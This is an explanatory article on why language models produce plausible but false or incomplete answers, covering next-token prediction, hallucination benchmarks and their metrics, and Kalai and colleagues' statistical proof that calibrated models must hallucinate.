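# Why language models give plausible but false or incomplete answers when a task goes beyond summarising

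## What a language model does when it summarises and when it answers without a source

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from a very large amount of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. People use them to condense documents, look up facts, compare treatments, draft legal arguments and survey whole fields of research, and the answers read equally smoothly whether they are right or wrong. When a model produces a plausible statement that is false, or that the text supplied to it doesn't support, the statement is called a hallucination.

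Summarising should be easy for a language model, because the facts are already in the supplied text. Most other requests require the model to supply at least some of the facts itself. The model generates text by the same process in both cases.

### How a model produces text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. They suspect this is partly why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when they asked how many Ds the word contains.

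Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. This is next-token prediction, and it fixes the probability of a whole text as a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". If "museum" has probability 0.5 after "she joined the", and "in" has probability 0.4 after "she joined the museum", then the continuation "museum in" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. No factor in the product measures whether the text is true. The probability reflects truth only to the extent that true continuations are also probable.

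The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of whichever token comes next in the text. Training lowers the average penalty per token, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one hundredth. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the preprint, says that the training text has no labels for true and false. The text consists only of examples of fluent language, and a wrong date in it counts as much as a right one.

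After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable results. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several such methods reduce false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The product formula still applies after post-training, which only changes the probabilities so that a useful reply or a refusal becomes more likely than a rambling continuation.

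To write an answer, the software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. It can take the most probable token each time, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. In May 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Always taking the most probable token would have removed the variation, but the model would quite possibly have given the same wrong date each time.

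### One notice, four tasks

Suppose a user pastes the following notice into a chatbot. Both the notice and its subject are inventions.

> Edda Thorvik (1921–1994) studied the lichens of sea cliffs. She joined the county museum at Kelsby in 1949 as its only botanist. In her one monograph, published in 1958, she argued that salt spray, not cold, sets the lower limit of lichen growth on north-facing rock. She retired in 1981.

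The user first asks for a one-sentence summary. The notice contains everything the model needs and is now part of the "text so far" in the formula, so after "Thorvik joined the Kelsby museum in" nearly all the probability should fall on 1949. Researchers call this a grounded task, and they call an answer faithful if it agrees with the supplied text. A faithful answer can still be false, since if 1949 is a misprint for 1948, a faithful summary repeats the misprint. The summary can also be unfaithful. It might say Thorvik joined the museum in 1958, or call her Norwegian, which the notice doesn't support. It might also leave out the argument about salt spray, the one thing she is known for. That would be an omission, meaning that something a complete answer would contain is missing. Omissions are hard to judge in a summary, because a summary is meant to leave things out, and which omissions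 matter depends on what the user needs.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called an error intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material from the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that nobody could infer from the document. One of their test articles, from the BBC, covered Zac Goldsmith's entry into the race for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A summarising system that wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" made an intrinsic error, because the article mentions Khan and the office but not that he had held it. Another system dated the election to 2016. That addition is extrinsic because the date isn't in the article, even though it is correct.

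Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems. In 73 to 79 per cent of the summaries, depending on the system, all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. They did the same for 77 per cent of the summaries BBC journalists had written for those articles, mostly because journalists add things they know. Over 90 per cent of the systems' additions that had no basis in the article were wrong, while the researchers assumed the journalists' additions were right and did not check them. The systems are long obsolete and were trained on journalists' summaries full of outside material, so the rates are little guide to the summaries one would get today. The study's more lasting finding is that an answer can depart from its source and still be true.

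Next the user asks where Thorvik took her doctorate. The notice contains no information about this, or even about whether she had one. A good reply would point that out and stop. This is abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. Any other reply has to draw on pretraining, as it would for a closed-book question, which the model must answer without a source or a search. If Thorvik were real and an obituary in the training text had named her university, the model might reproduce the name. If no such text existed, the formula would still return probabilities for what follows "She took her doctorate at the University of", and the likely candidates are places where botanists of her generation studied. One should expect this process to produce a specific, well-formed answer, but not expect the answer to be right.

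The older terms fit poorly here, because there is no source for the answer to contradict. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already changed them somewhat in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, where an intrinsic error contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. (Khan's imaginary term as mayor arguably changes class under these definitions.) Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the errors of chat models into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality, where factuality means agreement with the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who present the benchmark *HalluLens*, object that this conflates two problems. They want "hallucination" to cover only conflict with the user's input or with the training data. For example, a model whose training text ends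 in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answer Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had held the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.

The distinction is useful to a developer because newer data corrects a stale answer but does not reduce a model's tendency to invent. It is much less useful to the reader, who cannot inspect the training data and gets the wrong city in either case. The broader sense of the word, which covers both false and unsupported statements, fits the reader's situation better.

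Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a real case of invention in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the preprint's argument. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the letters most commonly stand for "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain.

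ChatGPT's reply began by saying, correctly, that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it still went on to invent a meaning. Claude's expansion has no B in it, so a reader could have caught the error by comparing it with the question, without knowing anything about finance. Both replies look like correct ones, down to the capital letters, and Claude's includes a supporting detail about the stock exchange.

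Whether the model's own probabilities could have served as a warning depends on calibration, the match between the probability a model gives to statements and the share of them that are true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 70 per cent chance. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. Even a well-calibrated model can produce false text. If it has no information about a stranger's birthday, it can reasonably spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, but a date sampled from that spread will be wrong 364 times in 365, and the text does not show the reader how low its probability was.

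The user's third question is how old Thorvik was when her monograph came out. The notice gives the years of her birth and of the monograph but not her age, so the model has to work it out. Subtracting 1921 from 1958 gives 37, but she was 36 if her birthday fell later in the year than the publication. The correct answer is therefore "36 or 37", and Maynez and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination, because it follows from the document. In working it out, though, the model might use the wrong pair of dates (1949 and 1921 give 28) or subtract incorrectly. An unqualified "37" is an easier error to miss. It may be right, but it assumes that she had already had her birthday that year, which the notice does not establish.

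Finally, the user asks for a survey of twentieth-century research on sea-cliff lichens. The notice supplies only one name and one thesis. The model has to rely on its training, or on a web search if the chatbot has one, for who else worked on the question, what they found, who disagreed with them and how much of it mattered. It must also compare these works and choose among them. The answer can contain every error from the earlier tasks, as well as new ones, such as crediting one author with another's result or citing a paper that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues call references a prominent source of hallucinations, and find this notable because most publications are listed in many places, including home pages, CVs and other people's bibliographies. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

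Omissions are also harder to notice in a survey. A reader can compare a summary with the notice and see what was left out. A survey might contain no false sentences and still miss the main school of thought in the field, or it might give Thorvik a whole page only because her notice was in the prompt. Someone who turned to the chatbot because they did not know the field is unlikely to notice either fault.

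### Five explanations and what divides them

Researchers explain these failures in five main ways, which overlap. The statistical explanation is that a model cannot reliably learn facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text, even if every sentence of that text is true. The incentive explanation is that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so developers who tune and choose models by their scores end up with models that guess. The imitation explanation is that a model trained on web text learns what people tend to write, including their misconceptions, and so learns the truth only where it matches what people write. The unused-knowledge explanation is that a model sometimes has the relevant fact, as its answer to a differently worded question shows, but fails to apply it. The reasoning explanation is that any step in an answer can be wrong,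 and later steps then build on the mistake.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether giving the model a source prevents false statements. If false statements come from missing facts, supplying the facts should prevent nearly all of them, whereas errors of reasoning should persist even when the model has the source. The second is why answers leave things out. Gaps in the training text can explain some omissions, but hardly those where the model produces the missing point as soon as someone asks for it. The third is whether newer models, web search and abstention remove the problem. Search should help most with rare facts, and a change in grading should make models abstain more often, but it is not clear that either would do much for a survey that leaves out half its field.

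## How false and incomplete answers are counted

Tests for false statements follow three main designs. Some use short questions that each have one known answer. Others require a long answer, which software splits into separate claims and checks one by one. In the third design, a model summarises a text and a second model checks whether the summary agrees with the text. People call each result a hallucination rate or a factuality score, but it may be a share of questions, answers, claims or summaries. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of models even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong.

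### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test of 100 closed-book questions. A answers 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and abstains on 6. B answers 45 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 57/100 = 57% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 37/100 = 37% | 5/100 = 5% |
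| Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 37/94 = 39% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 37/43 = 86% | 5/55 = 9% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 40 |

A is ahead on accuracy but behind on every other measure. Its rates of 37, 39 and 86 per cent all describe the same 37 answers. A user deciding whether to trust one of A's answers needs the 39 per cent figure. The 86 per cent figure shows that when A fails to produce the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

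The benchmark AA-Omniscience reports this last figure as its "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100 per cent. A model with 2 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 90 abstentions would have a rate of 8 per cent, although four in five of its answers would be wrong.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones treats the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one, but their relative weight depends on the user. If each wrong answer loses p points, A scores 57 − 37p and B scores 45 − 5p, so A scores higher when p is below 0.375 and B scores higher when p is above it. Someone who will check every answer anyway may reasonably prefer A, but a pharmacist looking up doses should prefer B.

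### Short questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 closed-book questions. Human trainers wrote each question to have a single, indisputable answer that will not change over time. One asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went Gold (23 October 2018). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions for which the two answers matched.

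SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. This makes the test hard enough to separate good models, but a model that fails 60 per cent of it may fail a much smaller share of the questions people ordinarily ask.

A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that includes a false statement is marked incorrect even if the statement is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and tentatively adds that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect. A reply that gives only part of the reference answer and contradicts none of it counts as not attempted, so "2018" for the Underwood question would be marked the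 same as "I don't know".

Other researchers do not always follow these rules. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, instructs the judge to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. Under that prompt, "2018" would most likely be marked incorrect. A model could therefore have two different error rates on SimpleQA for the same answers, and readers would have to check an appendix to find out why.

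SimpleQA reports accuracy, the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of those two figures:

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

A and B nearly tie on the F-score, at 0.59 and 0.60. The F-score also rewards some poor guesses, because one more attempt raises it on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. B would gain from any guess with a better than 30 per cent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues concede that the F-score encourages guessing and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

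The paper's results include a real pair similar to A and B, though both models are long out of date. GPT-4o got 38.2 per cent of the questions right and 60.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 per cent right and 36.1 per cent wrong, and abstained on 35 per cent. GPT-4o scored higher on F, by 38.4 to 35.0, but Claude scores higher if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, by −7 to −23.

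The reference answers contain mistakes too. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, looked into the disagreements and estimated that about 3 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. For instance, one question asked for the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was exhibited, but two years were correct. The automatic grader seems to be a smaller problem, because the researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two of the grades. An error of 3 per cent hardly mattered in 2024, when the best of these models got 43 per cent right, but it could change the ranking of models whose scores are a point or two apart. On its *Evals* page, Google DeepMind presents SimpleQA Verified, a reduced set of 1,000 questions, as a remedy for wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics.

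*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests professional knowledge rather than trivia. The researchers, who work for the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The system revised or removed ambiguous questions, and the researchers tried each question on models from several laboratories to make sure it was hard enough. They give the models under test no search tool and tell them to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

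A Gemini model grades the answers, and it has a fourth label for answers that are partially correct. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With c for correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions, the three main measures are:

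accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The boundary between partial and incorrect answers isn't always obvious, and it affects both the rate and the index. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is software version 1.5.0, because version numbers must match exactly. Jackson and colleagues chose the Gemini model because its grades were closer to human graders' than those of three other models they tried.

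The results show why readers should consider the hallucination rate alongside accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26 per cent. But that rate applies only to the 84 per cent of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 per cent of the whole test, more than the 16 per cent it got right. Grok 4 had a much higher rate, 64 per cent, but its accuracy was 39 per cent, so it gave about as many right answers as wrong ones.

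The index corrects for this, but a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model did this, since even the one that refused most often attempted 42 per cent of the questions. That is a fair defence of the published ranking, but a developer tuning a model to this index could still raise its score by making it refuse more.

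### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a survey can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole answer would be too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split answers into what they call atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators then checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia. The score of one biography is:

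precision = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't count. ChatGPT scored 58.3 per cent. PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with web search, scored 71.5 per cent.

The score counts 28.5 per cent of PerplexityAI's statements as failures, but these include facts that annotators could mark as irrelevant without checking them, so the figure doesn't measure how many statements were false. PerplexityAI often copied material from its search results that had little to do with the person, and the annotators marked more of its facts irrelevant than unsupported. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85 per cent.

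Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether they support each fact. For each of the three systems, the best variant of this checker came within two percentage points of the human score. Its judgments of individual facts are less reliable than its average scores, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in the average.

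In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three annotators check 786 atomic facts from biographies using the whole internet. FActScore matched the annotators' majority verdict only 70 per cent of the time, mainly because it checks facts against a single Wikipedia page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore marks the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed it as unsupported. Most requests to a chatbot have no matching page. In *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark made from real users' requests, FActScore instead checks each fact against the five closest Wikipedia topics.

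SAFE, the checker for the benchmark LongFact, uses Google instead. LongFact consists of prompts written by GPT-4 on 38 topics, each asking about an object or a concept. SAFE breaks the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim it writes search queries, five by default, and a language model decides whether the results support the claim. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84 per cent of the facts, but checking a single answer took nearly half an hour and cost about 49 cents. Their method, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, agreed on 89 per cent.

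Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found several faults in how SAFE divides an answer into claims. For example, SAFE extracted four claims from one remark about Longwood House, namely that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. One sentence can therefore add four supported claims to the total if it is true, or several unsupported claims if it is false.

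Song and colleagues also found that most "unsupported" claims had not been shown to be false. They gave human annotators 320 claims from model answers, along with the Google results for each. The annotators found support for 176 claims and a contradiction for only 9. The search results did not settle the other 135, often because the claim was too vague or no page mentioned some part of it. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and unsettled claims into one class, and SAFE likewise gives both kinds a single verdict of "not supported". Low precision on such a test may come from invented claims, but it may also come from obscure truths that a search engine could not confirm.

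Precision does not account for omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that contains hardly any errors. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. This is arguably the most important part of the story, but omitting it does not lower the biography's precision. A system can raise its precision by writing less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, report that models they trained to maximise FActScore consistently became more precise by covering less.

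LongFact's main measure, F1@K, tries to correct this by adding recall, the share of the wanted facts that an answer contains. Nobody has a list of all the facts that a good answer would contain, so the measure uses a target number, K, in place of a list. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the definitions, in which S is the number of supported claims:

precision = S / all claims

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

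F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 18 have support, and the tester has set K, the target number of supported facts, at 64. Precision is 18/20 = 0.90 and recall is 18/64 = 0.28. F1@K is then only 0.43, despite the high precision, because the answer is short.

The score depends on the choice of K. The same answer would score 0.90 with K at 20, but 0.30 with K at 100, the value used in *FactAlign* (2024). Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. The median is a sensible guide to normal length, but adding a few long-winded models to the comparison can raise K and lower the other models' scores.

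A deeper weakness is that K sets only how many facts an answer needs, not which ones. An account of Mary I with 64 true facts about her household and nothing about how she came to the throne would have perfect recall. F1@K therefore detects brevity, which is related to omission but isn't the same thing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares the answer with a list of facts that software extracts from documents it has retrieved for the question. This comes much closer to measuring what a reader means by an incomplete answer, although the test can't detect the omission of a fact that the retrieved documents don't contain.

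### Summaries and the models that judge them

A model's summary is in principle easier to check because the source is available. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the best-known public ranking of models on summarising. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, from fields such as law, medicine, sport and technology. Some are up to 32,000 tokens long. The model must write a concise summary of at most a fifth of the article's length, using only the information in it and making no inferences.

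HHEM, Vectara's model for detecting hallucinations, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles that the language model declined to summarise. Vectara also publishes the answer rate, since a model could otherwise improve its position by refusing the hard articles. It publishes the average length of the summaries too, but nothing in the procedure tests whether a summary contains the article's main point, so a summary that only repeated one accurate sentence from the first paragraph would score very well.

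These results all depend on HHEM, Vectara's automatic judge. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from Vectara, compared HHEM and other automatic judges with human readers. People read summaries by ten models from eight families and marked every passage that the source did not support, using three labels. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither in the source nor true. A "benign" one is also missing from the source, but general knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it. "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people differ.

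In a summary of the invented notice about Edda Thorvik, a statement that she joined the museum in 1958 would be unwanted, while an added remark that lichens are partnerships of fungi and algae would be benign. A claim that she spent her whole career at Kelsby might be questionable, because the notice says she joined in 1949 and retired in 1981 but does not quite say that she stayed there.

Even experts found the labelling hard. Most of the 11 annotators specialised in hallucination detection, but when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it rose to 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 when questionable cases were treated as a separate class.

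The ranking of models also depends on which labels are counted. If only unwanted hallucinations count, GPT-4o does better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 40 per cent of its summaries affected against 44 per cent. If all three kinds count, GPT-3.5 Turbo does better, with 61 per cent against 67 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third place to seventh because it made many additions that readers did not mind. Readers who want a strict record of the source should therefore use a different ranking from those who welcome helpful additions.

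Bao and colleagues then scored the automatic judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a judge flags and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. HHEM-2.1 reached 55 per cent. The best judge, RAGAS, which breaks the summary into claims and has GPT-4o check them, reached 62 per cent.

These poor results come from deliberately hard cases. Bao and colleagues selected source texts for which five automatic judges, one of them the open version of HHEM, disagreed about most of the ten summaries. The final set has 750 summaries of 75 texts. The judges should do better on ordinary summaries, though Bao and colleagues note that detectors of this type had also stayed below 80 per cent accuracy on two earlier benchmarks. A judge can be accurate enough to distinguish a model that makes many errors from one that makes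 few, yet be unable to rank two models that both make few errors, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

A judge's mistakes also distort the reported hallucination rate. Suppose that 5 out of 100 summaries contain a hallucination. A judge that catches 4 of them, but also flags a tenth of the 95 sound summaries, will report a rate of about 13.5 per cent, and most of the summaries it flags will be sound. A judge that misses many hallucinations and rarely flags sound summaries will report too low a rate. For nine of the 13 judges tested on FaithBench, more than 70 per cent of all errors were unwanted hallucinations that the judge had passed as consistent.

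### Why a rate from one test does not fit another

Late in 2025 the lowest hallucination rate was 26 per cent on AA-Omniscience, which tests answering from memory, and 3.3 per cent on Vectara's leaderboard, which tests summarising. The first is a percentage of only the expert questions that a model failed to answer correctly, while the second is a percentage of all the summaries that a different model wrote. Because the tasks and denominators differ, the figures don't show that summarising is eight times as safe as answering from memory.

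An error rate per claim cannot be converted into an error rate per summary, or the reverse, without information that the tests seldom publish. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's claims are unsupported and that these errors are independent. The model's precision would be 98 per cent on a test of the FActScore type. On a test that counts whole summaries, the same model, judged by the same standard of truth, would have at least one error in 18 per cent of summaries with 10 claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and in 33 per cent of those with 20.

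The length of an answer affects its precision even when the unit counted is the same. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5 per cent at about 100 words to 90.5 per cent at about 500. A laboratory that asks for short answers will therefore publish better figures than one that asks for as much detail as possible.

The tests also change. When Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with the present collection, the rates of the leading models rose sharply because the new articles are longer and harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy and renamed the index the Net Score. Most models now score lower although they have not changed, so a graph that joined old and new results would show a false decline.

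Two models' scores can be reliably compared only if both took the same version of the same test, with the same prompt and judge, and if the comparison accounts for how often each declined to answer. Even then, the model that scores better on biographies may not be better at surveying research. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on several kinds of long answer and found that a model that scores well on biographies does not necessarily score well on explanatory answers.

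## The statistical view: facts seen once cannot be learned reliably

Language models repeat some false statements from their training text, but a model trained only on true text would still invent facts. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a first proof of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

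The argument depends on the difference between rules and arbitrary facts. English spelling follows patterns that recur in every document, so a model learns them and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a person or a model guess another.

### Generating compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues define the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a model must sort finished statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements come from true text of the kind the model trained on, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can attempt this without further training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Statements with a probability above a chosen threshold are accepted, and the rest are rejected.

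The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error would have this probability if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

The table below lists the symbols in the proof and applies them to the birthday of Edda Thorvik, the invented botanist. The example uses a 365-day year and assumes that the model has no information about the date, so it gives every day the same probability.

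| Symbol | Meaning | Thorvik's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| V | The valid statements | The one true date |
| E | The plausible errors | The other 364 dates |
| p | The probability of each statement in the text from which the training data come | 1 for the true date |
| p̂ | The probability the model gives each statement | 1/365 for every date |
| err | The chance that the model generates an error | 364/365 |
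| err_iiv | The share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong | 1/2 |
| T | The statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold | None |
| δ | The difference between the total probability of T under p and under p̂ | 0 |

Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the model gets half the test wrong.

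The main theorem connects the two error rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For Thorvik's birthday this gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.73 per cent, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake in the test separately. The first is accepting an error as valid. Each wrongly accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. So the model's total probability of generating such errors is at least twice their contribution to err_iiv.

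Let r be the total probability under p of the true statements that the model rejects. These statements contribute r/2 to err_iiv, because true statements are half the test. Since the training distribution contains no errors, r is also all the probability that p places below the threshold. The model's own probability below the threshold differs from r by at most δ. Very little of it, at most |V|/|E|, can go to true statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

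The version with questions works the same way, except that it replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

A bound like this must allow for models that never make a false statement, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check that it does in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. Suppose the training distribution gives Thorvik's birthday half the time and "I don't know" the other half, while the model always gives "I don't know". Its err is 0. It rejects the true date, which makes up a quarter of the test, so 2 × err_iiv is 0.5. But δ is also 0.5, because the model always gives "I don't know" and the training distribution gives it only half the time. The bound is then slightly below zero, which is consistent with an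 err of 0. A model can avoid errors if δ is large, so the argument depends on showing that pretraining makes δ small.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

If δ is zero, the statements to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training distribution. This is a weak form of calibration that requires hardly any knowledge. The model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 meets it perfectly. An auditor could estimate δ by sampling statements from the training data and from the model, then comparing the share of each sample that lies above the threshold.

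Pretraining lowers the average penalty, −log p̂(x), over statements x from the training distribution. Suppose the statements in T make up 50 per cent of that distribution but 60 per cent of the model's output. Multiply the model's probability for every statement in T by a factor s, then rescale all its probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T)) − p(T) × log s

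The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), and its size is δ. In the example the slope is 0.1, so the penalty falls if s is a little below 1. It is lowest at s = 2/3, where T has a probability of 50 per cent under both distributions. As long as δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty, and training tends to produce it. This requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems a safe assumption for a network with billions of parameters. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 after pretraining are consistent with this argument, although they show a related form of calibration, not δ itself.

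The proof does not depend on writing one token at a time, so the same bound would apply to a system that composed whole documents at once, provided its developers had fitted it to the distribution of text. Autocomplete therefore cannot fully explain hallucination, though people often blame it on the grounds that a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" must finish the sentence somehow.

### Facts without a pattern

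To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how much of the Is-It-Valid test a model must fail. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala worked this out using an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she caught only once, Turing's estimate is that the next butterfly has a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a species she has not caught. This is because if she set aside one of the 100 at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that its species was absent from the other 99. A sample's missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from it, and a good estimate of it is the share of the sample made up of things that appear exactly once.

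In the setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse, each of N training examples consists of a question and either its correct answer or "I don't know". Some questions come up much more often than others. Each has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

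err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues prove this in their supplement. If the training data never answer a question, nothing the model learned can depend on the answer, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. By then the model has fixed which answers it accepts, so on average it fails half of the test on that question. Over all such questions, err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. The factor of 2 in the main theorem turns this into the whole missing mass, which can be replaced with sr using Turing's estimate. The term with √N allows for an unlucky sample.

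Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates each. Assume that the singleton rate is 20 per cent, N is 100 million and δ is zero. The floor is then

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

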